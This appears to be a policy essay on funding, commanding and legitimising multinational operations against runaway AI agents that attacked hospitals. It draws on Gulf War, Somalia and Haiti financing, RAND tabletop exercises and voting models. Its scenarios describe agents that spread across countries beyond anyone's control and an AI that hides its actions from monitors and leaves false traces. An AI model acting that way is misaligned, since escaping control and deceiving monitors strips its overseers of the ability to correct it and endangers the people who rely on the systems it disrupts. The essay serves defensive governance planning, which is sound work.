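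Some targets also lack a state's legal power to consent to an intervention or join a treaty. Suppose a militia controls the town in B where the servers stand. Its commander can let engineers into the building and promise not to shoot them, and they need that promise for their safety. But the commander cannot consent on B's behalf, so foreign police still need permission from B's government, unless they rely on another ground such as the disputed "unwilling or unable" claim. The militia also cannot join an ordinary treaty between states, but it could make a more limited promise. Since 2000, dozens of armed groups have signed pledges against landmines with Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation, and a group that wants recognition might sign a similar pledge not to use AI against hospitals.

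A runaway agent has no legal personality, so it can neither consent to its own removal nor owe anyone a duty under a treaty. It would be sensible to ask the agent to stop, and it might agree, but its agreement would bind nobody and other copies might carry on. Those who want to remove it still have to deal with the people and governments responsible for the computers it is using. If those computers are in thirty countries, they may need help from the police in each one.

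## Who pays for an intervention

Removing runaway agents from computers in thirty countries would take police, engineers and hosting firms weeks of work, and no treaty or fund settles who would pay for it. Governments have shared the costs of wars, peacekeeping missions and nuclear emergencies in several ways. The accounts of those efforts show how much of the promised money arrived and how late it was.

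### Four kinds of cost

The operation may be one of the cheaper items, since a few dozen specialists working for a month cost far less than a battalion. But someone has to pay beforehand to keep those specialists ready. In August 2025 the European Commission gave ENISA €36 million to run the EU Cybersecurity Reserve for three years, or €12 million a year to keep firms on call for the whole Union.

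Compensation could easily cost more than the operation. If police disconnect B's servers, the hosting firm's other customers lose service, and if A's company withdraws its model, clinics lose service even in countries that had nothing to do with the attack. In June, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for 18 days under a US government order. The order cost the government almost nothing to issue, and the government did not take customers' losses into account. By contrast, the nuclear treaty reproduced in the UK government's *Convention Supplementary Compensation Nuclear Damage* (2025) counts both the cost of preventive measures and any further loss they cause as nuclear damage. Under a similar rule for AI, a clinic could claim for losses from the shutdown as well as from the attack.

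The last cost is monitoring. Emotet came back ten months after police seized its servers, so someone would have to keep looking for surviving copies of the agents for at least a year. Governments will probably find this the hardest part to fund, because by then the hospitals will be working again and the press will be covering other stories.

### Each participant pays for itself

Under the simplest arrangement, every participant pays its own people and uses its own equipment. Members of the Proliferation Security Initiative do this, and the police forces that took down Emotet largely did too. Nobody has to negotiate a budget, and much of the cost is salaries that governments would pay anyway.

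The sums can still be enormous, as they were for the United States in the 1991 Gulf War. *Allied Contributions in Support of Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (Conahan, 1991), testimony from Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), put the total American cost at more than $100 billion. About $50 billion of this was the existing investment in paying, equipping and maintaining a force of 540,000 people. The allies' contributions went towards the war's additional costs, which the White House budget office estimated at $61 billion.

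The weakness of this arrangement is that the states with the best specialists pay the most and can decline to take part if they feel safe. C would get a lot of help against an internet-wide botnet, but perhaps very little if the agents attacked only C.

### The state that asks for help pays

Article 7 of the IAEA's *Convention on assistance in the case of a nuclear accident* (1986) lets a state that provides help choose whether to charge for it. In deciding, the state must consider the nature of the accident, where it began, and the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities. If it charges, the requesting state must reimburse it promptly after receiving the bill, but the helping state can later waive or postpone payment.

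Article 10 adds a potentially larger liability. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, the requesting state may not sue its helpers for damage they do on its territory, and it must deal with claims that others bring against them. It must also compensate the helpers for staff who die or are injured and for lost equipment. These duties do not apply where individuals caused the harm through wilful misconduct, and a state may opt out of them when it joins, entirely or for cases of gross negligence.

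This works well for an engineer who wipes the wrong disk in one of C's hospitals, because C asked for the help and the damage is in C. But if the engineer, while helping C, wipes a clinic's files on servers in B with B's permission to work there, C's duty doesn't apply, because it covers only damage on territory or in areas under C's jurisdiction or control. B would want somebody to accept liability before it let the team in, so an AI version of the convention should specify who that is.

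Reimbursement is easiest when the victim is rich. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, the states with the most to fear from Iraq, pledged $16.8 billion and $16.0 billion to the United States for the Gulf War, together about 61% of what all the allies pledged. A poor country with failing hospitals might delay asking for help while its finance ministry worked out the cost. Under the convention, those who help must consider such a country's needs but may still charge it.

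### Assessed contributions

The UN funds peacekeeping through assessed contributions based on national income, with a surcharge for the Security Council's permanent members. The United States currently owes about 26% and China about 24%. If the UN paid for an AI operation in this way, these two countries, home to most leading developers, would owe about half the bill, and no one would have to decide whose model was to blame.

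Members do not always pay what they owe. France and the Soviet Union refused to help pay for peacekeeping in the Congo, even after the International Court of Justice advised in 1962 that the costs were UN expenses. A state can lose its vote in the General Assembly for non-payment only once it owes two full years' contributions.

A newer difficulty is getting the Council to use the money. Resolution 2719 of December 2023 allows African Union missions with a Council mandate to draw up to 75% of their funding from UN assessed contributions. The obvious candidate was the African Union's force in Somalia (AUSSOM), which fights the Islamist group al-Shabaab. According to The Global Observatory's *With AUSSOM’s Funding Challenges Here to Stay* (2026), the force needed $196 million for 2025, mostly for soldiers' stipends of $1,000 a month. The UN could have supplied up to $147 million of that. Successive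 US administrations resisted, partly because of pressure from Congress, and the Council never agreed to apply the resolution.

Donors did not fill the gap. The European Union, which had paid most of the stipends, was cutting its funding, and a fundraising event in New York in September 2025 produced no substantial new pledges. By January 2026, pledges for 2025 stood at $48.6 million, a quarter of what the force needed, and the force also had $93.9 million in older debts. Some countries had reportedly stopped rotating their troops, and The Global Observatory predicted that the soldiers would become less willing to fight. In April the EU found another $87 million to fund the force until the end of June, according to Africa Confidential.

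The force held together because neighbours such as Ethiopia and Kenya had their own reasons to stay. A coalition against AI agents might also survive a missed payment if its members feared for their own hospitals. But private security firms on contract would have less reason than Ethiopia to keep working unpaid.

### A voluntary trust fund

The international missions in Haiti have tried both voluntary and assessed funding. The Kenyan-led force that began fighting the gangs controlling most of the capital in 2024 relied on a voluntary trust fund and donated equipment. It was supposed to have 2,500 members, but lack of funds helped keep it at around 1,000, as AP's *Haiti's new UN-backed gang-fighting force exceeds funding expectations* (2026) reported. In September 2025 the Security Council replaced it with a Gang Suppression Force of up to 5,500.

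The Council also split the costs. The UN peacekeeping budget now pays for an office that supplies food, fuel, accommodation, transport and medical care. Stipends, insurance, training and some equipment still depend on voluntary contributions, according to PassBlue's *The New UN-Backed Anti-Gang Force Is Finally Arriving in Haiti* (2026). The trust fund has done better this time. By 8 July, 15 states had pledged $223.5 million, and the fund had received $184.2 million and paid out $67.5 million (United Nations, 2026).

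Yet the force had only 1,083 military personnel in Haiti on that date, and nearly $117 million was unspent. The Dominican foreign minister told the Council that the main obstacle was a shortage of aircraft to bring in troops and equipment, and the American ambassador asked other countries to lend some (Diario Libre's *Estados Unidos pide apoyo aéreo para completar el despliegue de la fuerza* (2026)). In an AI intervention, the shortage would probably be of engineers who understand the agents. Many of them work for a handful of companies, and a trust fund could not hire them quickly if their employers refused to release them.

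Voluntary money also tends to arrive late. In early March 1991, just after the fighting in the Gulf had stopped, the allies still owed the United States $38.6 billion of the $53.5 billion they had pledged, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PAYING THE COSTS*. The total received reached $46.1 billion by July and $53.7 billion by April 1992. The United States could afford to wait. Congress had also appropriated $15 billion in case contributions fell short, and GAO concluded in 1991 that the government would not need it. A small coalition helping C would have no such reserve.

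Aid to countries hurt by the Gulf crisis came more slowly. GAO's *Persian Gulf* (1991) records that donors pledged about $16.2 billion in economic assistance to these countries, chiefly Turkey, Egypt and Jordan. By October 1991, $10.6 billion (65%) had arrived, while the United States had received about 90% of the money pledged to it. The comparison is rough because much of this aid was loans or project grants, but it is a reason not to count on voluntary funds to compensate bystanders.

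### Charging the developers

Governments could instead make AI companies pay, either through a levy on every large developer before anything goes wrong or through a liability charge on the company whose system caused the emergency. A levy of 0.1% on a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would raise $50 million, around four times the Cybersecurity Reserve's annual budget.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, uses nuclear power as a model. American insurers in the 1950s would not cover a reactor accident of unknown size, and companies would not build reactors without cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators buy as much private insurance as they could get, roughly $60 million, and the government promised up to $500 million more. Since 1975 the law has also made reactor owners share the cost of a large accident at any of their plants, so each has a financial interest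 in the others' safety. The same incentive would be useful among AI developers.

The Paris Convention, which covers much of western Europe, has three layers of compensation. The operator's insurance provides at least €700 million, the state where the reactor stands adds €500 million, and the member states together add €300 million. The operator is liable even if nobody proves fault, and victims bring claims only against the operator.

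The layers are used from the bottom up, so the company would pay all of a $120 million bill for the hospital attack. A botnet on the scale Amodei described would use up all three layers and leave most victims with very little. This kind of fund suits emergencies between those extremes.

The operator of an AI system is also much harder to identify than the operator of a reactor. An AI system may have a developer, a second company that adapted it, a customer who gave it a task and a firm that rents out the servers. Tran doubts that it is practical to make one of them bear all the liability. For instance, the model may have been adapted by a small company in a poor country that could never pay. The states would also have to agree on what counts as an AI incident. If a gang uses an open-weight model, the only party to bill may be the developer that gave the model away, possibly from a country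 outside the scheme. A general levy handles that case better, though developers of closed models would complain, with some justice, about paying to deal with incidents caused by models that compete with their own.

Tran is more sceptical about using taxpayers' money. Vaccines and stable banks benefit everyone, whereas companies build AI largely for profit, so a public guarantee could leave taxpayers covering the losses while companies keep the profits. Such a guarantee might also make developers less careful. The argument is weaker where a government runs the system itself or pays a company to develop it. In any case, C's patients need treatment whether or not the company's insurance is adequate.

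### Private donations

Private gifts paid for almost none of the Gulf War. GAO's *Operations Desert Shield/Storm* (1992) counted $688,000 from individuals, about $1 for every $78,000 from foreign governments. Private money could matter more in an AI emergency, because many technology founders could pay for a $120 million operation themselves, and some would have strong opinions about how to run it.

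American law makes such gifts difficult. Unless a statute lets them accept gifts, federal agencies must normally pass any money they receive to the Treasury and may spend only what Congress has appropriated. These rules stop a president from using outside money to run a policy that Congress has refused to fund. For the Gulf War, Congress created a special account for contributions in October 1990, and the Pentagon could move money out of it only into authorised accounts. A donation in October 2025 tested the limits on gifts. During a government shutdown, the Pentagon accepted $130 million towards soldiers' pay from a private donor, whom the New York Times identified as the billionaire Timothy Mellon. Critics doubted that the Pentagon's power to accept gifts covered this donation.

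A similar rule applies to free labour. US agencies may not accept voluntary services except in emergencies that threaten human life or property. If A were the United States, the company could probably lend engineers to the government while ventilators were failing, but not for a year of monitoring afterwards.

The UN can accept private money if the donor's purpose fits its aims, but it needs further approval if a gift would commit it to additional spending. A private donor can avoid these rules by paying a security firm directly, and the firm can then work for C's hospitals with C's permission. This is lawful in many countries, but the donor can stop paying at any time.

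### A $120 million operation

Suppose the hospital operation costs $120 million: $15 million for keeping the specialists ready, $30 million for clearing the servers and hospital networks, $50 million for compensation and $25 million for monitoring. These figures and the table's weights of 60, 30 and 10 are invented. Under those weights, A, whose company built the agents, pays most of the bill, and C, the victim, pays the least.

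| Arrangement | A | B | C | A's company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C reimburses everyone | $0 | $0 | $120m | $0 |
| Weights of 60, 30 and 10 | $72m | $36m | $12m | $0 |
| Levy or charge on the developer | $0 | $0 | $0 | $120m |
| A withholds; nobody fills the gap | $0 | $36m | $12m | $0 |
| A withholds; B and C fill the gap in proportion | $0 | $90m | $30m | $0 |

If A withholds its share and nobody else covers it, the operation has $48 million. After paying for the specialists and for clearing the machines, it would have $3 million left for compensation and monitoring, which were meant to get $75 million. The ventilators would work again, but the clinics that lost service would get almost nothing and nobody would be looking for surviving copies of the system.

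B and C could cover the shortfall in proportion to their original shares. B's bill would then rise from $36 million to $90 million because another government had broken its promise, and B would have good reason to withdraw its consent to the work on its servers.

Late payment could do similar damage. If contributors paid at the same rate as in the Gulf War, the coalition would have about $33 million on the day it cleared the last server. It would have to borrow the rest or ask the security firms to wait for payment.

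A's company might also offer the missing $72 million, perhaps to protect its reputation, and C would find it hard to refuse. That company, whose agents attacked the hospitals, would then pay for 60% of the operation, including the investigation into what went wrong.

### What money buys

A company that funds an investigation into its own AI system could influence the findings without bribing anyone. It could ask to see the draft, or prefer contractors who also work for it. It would gain a lot if investigators blamed a criminal customer rather than its training methods. Companies could also pay for action against their rivals. A group of closed developers might fund every operation against open-weight models and none against hosted ones. Even if each operation were justified, the selection would favour the companies that paid.

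Governments influence operations by earmarking money, which means giving it only for a stated purpose. Japan reserved $961 million of its Gulf War contribution for transport, and Germany reserved $272 million. This did little harm, because the United States had large transport bills. Gifts in kind matched American needs less well. South Korea offered aircraft and ships after the war, and the Pentagon replied that it needed no more aircraft. In an AI operation, donors would probably earmark money for their own banks and power grids before anyone offered to pay for monitoring in B.

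A vague pledge can cause a dispute even between allies. In January 1991 Japan promised $9 billion, which American officials took to be entirely for the United States. In February the Japanese government announced that it was for the multinational forces, and it later gave $700 million to other countries. The yen also fell, which reduced the dollar value of the pledge. Conahan knew of no formal written agreement. In July President Bush accepted Japan's version.

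#### Stopping a mission by stopping the money

A large donor can end a mission without voting against it. On 1 July 2026 the United States told the African Union that it would stop paying for the Somalia force's support at the end of the year. According to ISS Africa's *Rethinking the AU's Somalia peace mission after US funding cuts*, it would not veto a renewal of the mandate but would block any UN logistical or operational support. The force could therefore lose its fuel, food and medical services while keeping its legal authority. Dawn's *AU calls meeting as US stops funds for Somali army* (2026) quotes a senior African diplomat who called the mission "finished". According to allAfrica (2026), the African Union and the EU were still calling for predictable funding in November.

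The UN office that supplies the force already received assessed contributions, which were supposed to be more reliable. Its budget for 2025–26 was $537 million. In August 2025 the White House in effect cancelled the American contribution, about a quarter of the total.

The United States had an argument, because it had given nearly $2 billion to UN missions in Somalia since 2007 and more than $1.6 billion for the African troops there, and al-Shabaab still held large parts of the country. In 2018 a similar threat from the EU had pushed the African Union to start planning an exit, for which it had made no preparations. Donors who could never stop paying would have little means of ending a failed mission. Six months' notice gives a peacekeeping force some time to adapt, but in an AI operation a donor could withdraw while a network was only half cleared.

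States can also use assessed budgets to influence an intervention less visibly. In June, Human Rights Watch's *China Pressures UN to Slash Human Rights Funding in Haiti* (2026) reported that China was pressing the UN's budget committee to cut human rights posts, including essential ones in the new Haiti support office. The Council had already approved that office, but states could still bargain over its staffing in a committee that few people follow. A state that disliked an AI investigation could try to cut the investigators' posts in the same way.

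Paying does not always bring control. In May, Canada, Germany and Qatar were the largest donors to the Haiti trust fund, but only Canada was in the six-state group that governs the force. The UN supplies the force but has no role in monitoring or evaluating it, the UN's spokesman said in September (Infobae's *Guterres reitera su apoyo a la fuerza contra las pandillas en Haití* (2026)).

### Paying before anything happens

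The best protection against this is to collect the money before anyone knows which company or country an operation will involve. Governments and developers could pay into one fund every year, without earmarks, and agree in advance on each contributor's share. A developer that contributed in March could not make its payment depend on whose agents escaped in July. The fund's managers could release a first instalment, say $10 million, without asking the contributors, so specialists could start work the same day.

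The fund should hold cash. A promise to pay a fixed share can be cancelled, as happened with the UN's Somalia office, but a government cannot easily take back money it has already paid. Finance ministries dislike idle money, but in quiet years the fund could pay for preparation, as the Cybersecurity Reserve does. Capping each contributor's share, perhaps at 20%, would reduce the damage if one left. The cap would also rule out the 60% share in the example, so A would have to pay the amount above the cap through a separate charge on its company.

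A pooled fund is still open to some influence. Large contributors can threaten to skip next year's payment, and whoever appoints the fund's managers has power over every operation. Companies would also want board seats in return for their payments. A reasonable compromise would let them inspect the accounts but not vote on particular cases.

Compensation needs to be paid fastest, because a clinic that has lost its records may not survive a long lawsuit. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the vaccine programme Covax compensated people in poorer countries for serious vaccine injuries without requiring them to prove fault. An AI fund could similarly pay the hospitals in C and the customers cut off in B within weeks, then recover the money from A's company if the evidence supported a claim.

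## Who directs a joint intervention, and on what evidence

A fund that pays out on the first day is of little use if ten governments then spend a week arguing about who directs the intervention. Whoever directs it will also have to act on evidence that may be incomplete or wrong.

### Four command arrangements

Governments acting together have let one state lead, set up a joint command, relied on an international technical body, or acted separately on an agreed timetable. These arrangements differ in who may start, change and stop an operation, and in how they accommodate national reservations, the limits a government sets on what its own people and equipment may do.

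| Arrangement | Who starts it | Who changes it | Who stops it | What reservations do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead state | The lead state | The lead state, perhaps after consulting | The lead state; others can only leave | Shift more of the work to the leader |
| Joint command | The member governments together | The commander, within the agreed plan | The governments together; the commander can pause | Make some orders fail |
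| Technical body | Its member states, usually at the host's request | Its experts, on technical matters | Its member states, or the host by withdrawing consent | Hide machines or data from the experts |
| Separate national actions | Each state, at the agreed hour | All the states, by agreeing on a new timetable | Each state, for its own part | Leave the agents running in that country |

A lead state can move fastest because its chain of command already exists. In July 1950 the Security Council asked the countries defending South Korea to put their forces under a commander the United States would choose. The other contributors could advise but had no vote on how to fight. When President Truman told reporters that November that use of the atomic bomb was under active consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, had to fly to Washington to argue against it.

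In an AI emergency, the country with the most engineers would be the natural leader, and this would often be the developer's home state. If A led the hospital operation, A's officials would decide how closely to examine A's own company.

In a joint command, the governments approve a plan together and one commander carries it out. In June 1999 Russian troops reached Pristina airport in Kosovo before NATO did. NATO's supreme commander, the American general Wesley Clark, wanted the British general on the ground, Michael Jackson, to block the runway. Jackson refused, saying he would not start a third world war. The British government supported him, and the order lapsed.

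A commander can plan around a reservation that is known in advance. For years Germany kept most of its troops in northern Afghanistan, and NATO sent other countries' troops to the south. A reservation does more harm when a government adds it partway through an operation. Suppose a joint team has isolated thirty of forty servers when one government learns that its country's largest bank rents the other ten. If that government tells its engineers to stop, the agents on those ten servers could spread back to machines the team has just cleaned.

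A technical body has expertise and some claim to neutrality, but it depends on what states show it. Syria agreed in 2013 to give up its chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) set the detailed timetable and inspected the work, while Danish and Norwegian ships carried the chemicals away. The last of Syria's declared chemicals left the country in June 2014. International investigators later blamed Syrian forces for a sarin attack in 2017.

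No such body exists for AI. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), proposes building on the AI safety institutes, public bodies in several countries that test advanced models. The institutes already run joint tests and have agreements with the leading companies. The paper proposes giving them formal duties in a crisis, funding for those duties, and rapid-response teams that both advise and operate across borders. It suggests starting with allies that already share intelligence. That is realistic, but China was not a founding member of the institutes' network, so the teams might have no contacts in one of the two countries that matter most.

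When countries act separately, none has to accept a foreign commander or enter another's networks. The police operation against Emotet worked largely this way. The weak point is timing, because agents could survive in a country that acts slowly and then return to the others. Delay created a similar risk in 2008, after the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that turns web addresses into the numbers computers use. Software companies prepared their fixes in secret and released them together on 8 July, but details of the flaw leaked within two weeks, before many networks had installed the fix.

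For the hospital attack, a mixture looks best. Each state would act on its own machines at the same hour, using evidence from a shared technical team, and one named coordinator could order all of them to pause for a few hours. B would have to take part or let others in. If it did neither, the coalition would need one of the disputed legal grounds for acting without B's consent.

### RAND's simulated cabinets

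A well-run command will still choose badly if it is wrong about the attacker. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran, starting in spring 2025, with a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 people played the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on national security.

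In the first half, a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. The players' preferred response depended almost entirely on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they saw an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If they suspected a runaway AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

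The players said that if they could not tell whether more attacks were coming, they would lean towards harsher and more preventive action, even if it was disruptive. They also looked for "no-regret" steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

In the second half, a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack. The agents had spread around the world, were taking over factories and did not communicate. According to Smith and colleagues, many players thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. All four groups wanted China's help and said a back channel set up beforehand would be useful. They wanted to shut down only the systems most at risk, but they did not know which those were or whether the government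 could shut them down. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications needed to organise a response. That problem would be worse for a coalition, whose members would have to vote over the same networks.

The exercises show how a group of informed Americans reasoned, which is weaker evidence of what a real cabinet would do. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and the third session included only one person who had worked in government. Everybody played an American official, so the exercises didn't test whether China would cooperate. RAND has since used the method in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which senior officials played cabinet members. A session that brought together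 officials from several countries would be a better test of joint command.

#### Extreme options

All four American groups wanted to strike back at the agents but were unsure how. Another RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), examined three extreme measures, including shutting down the internet, that the United States could in theory take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. Vermeer concluded that none was likely to be reliable. Some would do enormous damage to services people depend on, and one carried a risk of nuclear escalation. Acting alone and in a hurry would be risky and probably not enough, so governments should coordinate before a crisis and put most effort into preventing one.

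The study is preliminary and deliberately leaves out local measures such as isolating a single data centre, so its findings don't count against clearing the servers in B. The findings are still a strong argument against letting one frightened government decide on a measure that would harm every country.

### What the evidence has to show

Attribution can mean identifying the machines, the model, the person who gave the instructions or the state that is legally responsible. Few measures require all of these. To isolate a server, the coalition must show that the attack is coming from it. To have a model switched off, the coalition must know whose model it is. In July, it didn't learn this until a week after the intrusion ended. To make an arrest, police must identify a person who gave the instructions, and there may not be one. To take countermeasures against B, the coalition must also show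 that B itself broke international law. The coalition can therefore start with the measures that need the least proof and keep investigating.

Attackers can plant false clues. In February 2018 malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Parts of the malware looked like the work of North Korean hackers, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers and said they had imitated North Korean code. An AI agent that has learned to hide its actions from a monitor might leave misleading traces without anyone telling it to.

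Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to investigate together and announce their findings jointly. They cite Covid-19 as a warning, because disputes over the virus's origin helped prevent a common response. But joint investigations can be slow. After a missile destroyed a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine in July 2014, investigators from five countries took more than two years to announce that the launcher had come from Russia. In the first days of an AI emergency, a coalition could realistically publish only a short statement of what it knows about the machines, noting what it doesn't know about the people involved.

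Removing an agent can also destroy the best evidence of what it was. Before wiping a server, the team should copy its disks and memory, record the time, and seal the copies so that any later change can be detected. If patients are in danger, the team may have to disconnect the server first and then copy whatever data remains. The company in A should save the exact version of the model and its instructions, but it should not hold the only copy, because it has the most to lose from what they reveal.

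Two teams should then examine the evidence separately, just as the OPCW sends samples from suspected chemical attacks to at least two laboratories. If one team uses an AI model to read the logs, as Hugging Face did, the other should use a different model or check the important entries by hand.

### The unilateralist's curse

Good evidence makes mistakes rarer, but how often a mistake leads to action also depends on how many states must agree. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse cases in which any member of a group can act alone and the action affects everyone. The members all mean well, and each judges independently whether the action would do good. Some are too optimistic and others too pessimistic, but the action happens as soon as the most optimistic member is convinced. In 1859, many people could have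 released wild rabbits in Australia. One landowner, Thomas Austin, thought they would do little harm and released them, and rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

In the mathematical version, the action has a true value *V*, and each of *N* members sees *V* plus a random error. If *V* is negative, each member has a probability *p* of wrongly believing it positive. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one member acts by mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For example, if *V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, *p* is about 0.16, so with four members the chance of a mistake is about 50%.

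Suppose ten states can each disable the servers in B, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging that they should be disabled. If any one state may act, the chance of a mistaken intervention is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Requiring all ten to agree almost removes that danger, but it can also block a warranted intervention. If each state recognises the need to intervene with probability 0.8, all ten do so only 0.8^10 of the time, or about 11%. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the same problem in reverse, and give the Security Council veto as an example.

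| Votes needed out of ten | Chance that a mistaken intervention goes ahead | Chance that a warranted one goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Almost 100% |
| 3 | About 1% | Almost 100% |
| 6 | About 3 in a million | 97% |
| 8 | Almost zero | 68% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 11% |

On these figures, a six-vote majority is far better than either extreme, and even three votes would do well.

#### Shared mistakes

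Real governments do not err independently, so the table overstates how reliable majorities are. Allied governments share intelligence, follow the same powerful country and would probably all depend on the same company's logs. When several governments repeat a claim from one source, their agreement is no better evidence than one government's word. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on one informant, known as Curveball, who had talked to German intelligence and later admitted lying.

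Suppose ten states vote on whether to intervene, and each has a 5% chance of being mistaken. If their errors are independent, the chance that a majority of six is wrong is about 3 in a million. If all ten rely entirely on a single report, they are all right or all wrong together, and the chance of a mistake is 5% whether the rule requires one vote or ten. Even a 2% chance that a false report convinces every state would raise the majority's error rate to at least 2%. A coalition should therefore care more about separate sources than about the number of members. It could require that at least two of the six votes rest on evidence that different teams collected.

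Governments can also learn from each other's choices, a possibility that *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* explores. On the figures above, one vote in favour and nine against is about 77,000 times more likely when the intervention is a mistake than when it is warranted. The true ratio would be much smaller, because the nine might share a mistake or might be holding back because B sells them gas. But a government that is alone in favour should at least ask what evidence the others have seen.

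#### The case for acting alone

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that lone action has often been valuable, and quotes Bostrom and colleagues admitting that history does not clearly support their principle. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with the same access would presumably have disagreed. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone action better than its failures.

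The objection is persuasive for warnings. A state that sees a danger others have missed should be free to publish its evidence, call C's hospitals and disconnect its own machines. If the state is wrong, it mostly harms itself, and the damage is easy to repair. The state has a much weaker case for damaging computers abroad before anyone else has checked its reasoning.

Bostrom and colleagues also ask who should vote, and suggest it may be fair to exclude a state that intends to act whatever the result. Every voter should therefore promise to accept the outcome. C should have a vote even if it has no specialists and cannot act itself, because its patients are the ones in danger. B's view matters too, but if B could block the decision, the coalition would again depend on B's consent.

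### Triggers and graded responses

Ten governments will vote faster if they have agreed beforehand what would justify a vote. Chatham House recommends that governments prepare emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions. Officials could then quickly demand data from companies, temporarily restrict systems and activate international channels. Courts would set limits, and the government would have to be open about what it did. Chatham House also recommends drafting international agreements before an emergency, in sections that states can combine to suit the event. It cites the 2016 deal to phase down HFCs, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, which was reached relatively quickly because a draft had existed for years.

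The proposal leaves the exact conditions open. In the hospital case, the trigger might be that agents have disrupted emergency care in at least one hospital and two teams have traced them to the same servers. An attacker can stay just below any fixed threshold, and a hostile state can fake an attack that crosses it so that others cut off B. Automatic steps should therefore be easy to reverse. For most of the trading day, for example, American stock exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7%, and a false alarm does little lasting harm.

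Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, makes a similar distinction. Automatic circuit breakers suit accidents, such as AI systems reacting to each other too fast for people to follow. An AI that works against its operators calls for deliberate escalation, with approval from a higher level at each step. The framework has three classes of response: measures affecting at most one data centre, restrictions on networks and computing across a wider area, and the shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power. The last would itself be catastrophic and require the highest political approval. The framework is designed for extreme cases and largely sets aside how to detect and verify them, so a coalition would have to add its own rules of evidence.

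A coalition of ten might combine these ideas as follows. The numbers are illustrative, and a vote would not replace B's consent or another legal ground.

| Step | Evidence | Who decides | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save logs and suspend accounts | One credible report | Each company or state, on its own systems | 72 hours |
| Isolate listed servers | Two teams trace the attack to them | B, or six states if they have another legal ground | 7 days |
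| Remove the agents | The same, plus a successful test of the removal tool | B, or six states if they have another legal ground | 14 days |
| Act against a government | Proof of its legal responsibility | Each government, after a joint finding | 30 days |

The table omits the use of force because a majority vote in a coalition is a poor substitute for Security Council authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence.

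### Ending the action

Stopping a joint operation should be easier than starting one, but no single government should be able to end it, because one nervous minister could then halt the work with the agents only partly removed. It would be better to let each participant demand one six-hour pause, after which the work resumes unless a majority objects. Teams that lose contact with the coordinator should keep existing measures in place and start no new ones.

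Gruetzemacher argues that responders should maintain each measure against a hostile AI until they have verified that the threat is gone, because surviving copies may otherwise restart as soon as the network returns. This conflicts with giving each measure an expiry date. The coalition could resolve this by requiring those who want to extend a measure to present new evidence and win a new vote. At the outset, it would set a test for whether the threat is gone, such as 14 days without any sign of the agents on the listed servers and a search by a team that did not do the removal.

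If the test fails, a six-vote majority could renew the measure once for the same servers. If the renewed measure also fails, the governments should have to approve a different plan, since a third attempt with the same tool would probably fail too. A review months later, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, can lead to penalties for a bad decision, but it cannot restore data a hospital has lost.

When the test succeeds, the coalition hands the servers back to B with a full record of what the teams changed. The servers would first run with restricted network access while engineers check them. Monitoring can continue for a year, but monitoring inside B requires B's permission, and the monitors should have no power to restart the operation.

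## Tests of legitimacy applied to each route

Even if a coalition follows all its own rules on evidence and voting, people outside it can still ask what entitles ten governments to decide. They can ask the same about a minister who orders a shutdown or four companies that close an account. There is no accepted test of legitimacy for interventions against AI systems, but scholars and two international commissions have written tests for similar problems.

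### Where the tests come from

An institution can be legitimate in the sense that people believe it has the right to rule, or in the sense that it really has that right. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) focus on the second sense, as it applies to bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the Security Council. They require less than full justice, because people who disagree about justice still need institutions they can all support.

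The simplest test is whether states consented to the institution, and Buchanan and Keohane find it inadequate. A dictatorship that abuses its citizens has no right to speak for them, so its consent adds no legitimacy. A weak democracy may sign because staying out would do it too much harm. Even a government accountable to its voters is not accountable to foreigners. Their own standard still normally requires the continuing consent of democratic states. The institution must also avoid persistent serious injustice, do its job about as well as any feasible alternative would, and act in line with its own rules and goals. Outsiders can seldom check this, so the institution must publish its reasons and give critics the information they need to dispute them.

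This standard fits an ad hoc coalition only loosely, because a group that exists for two weeks has no record to examine. It fits a treaty body or the Council much better.

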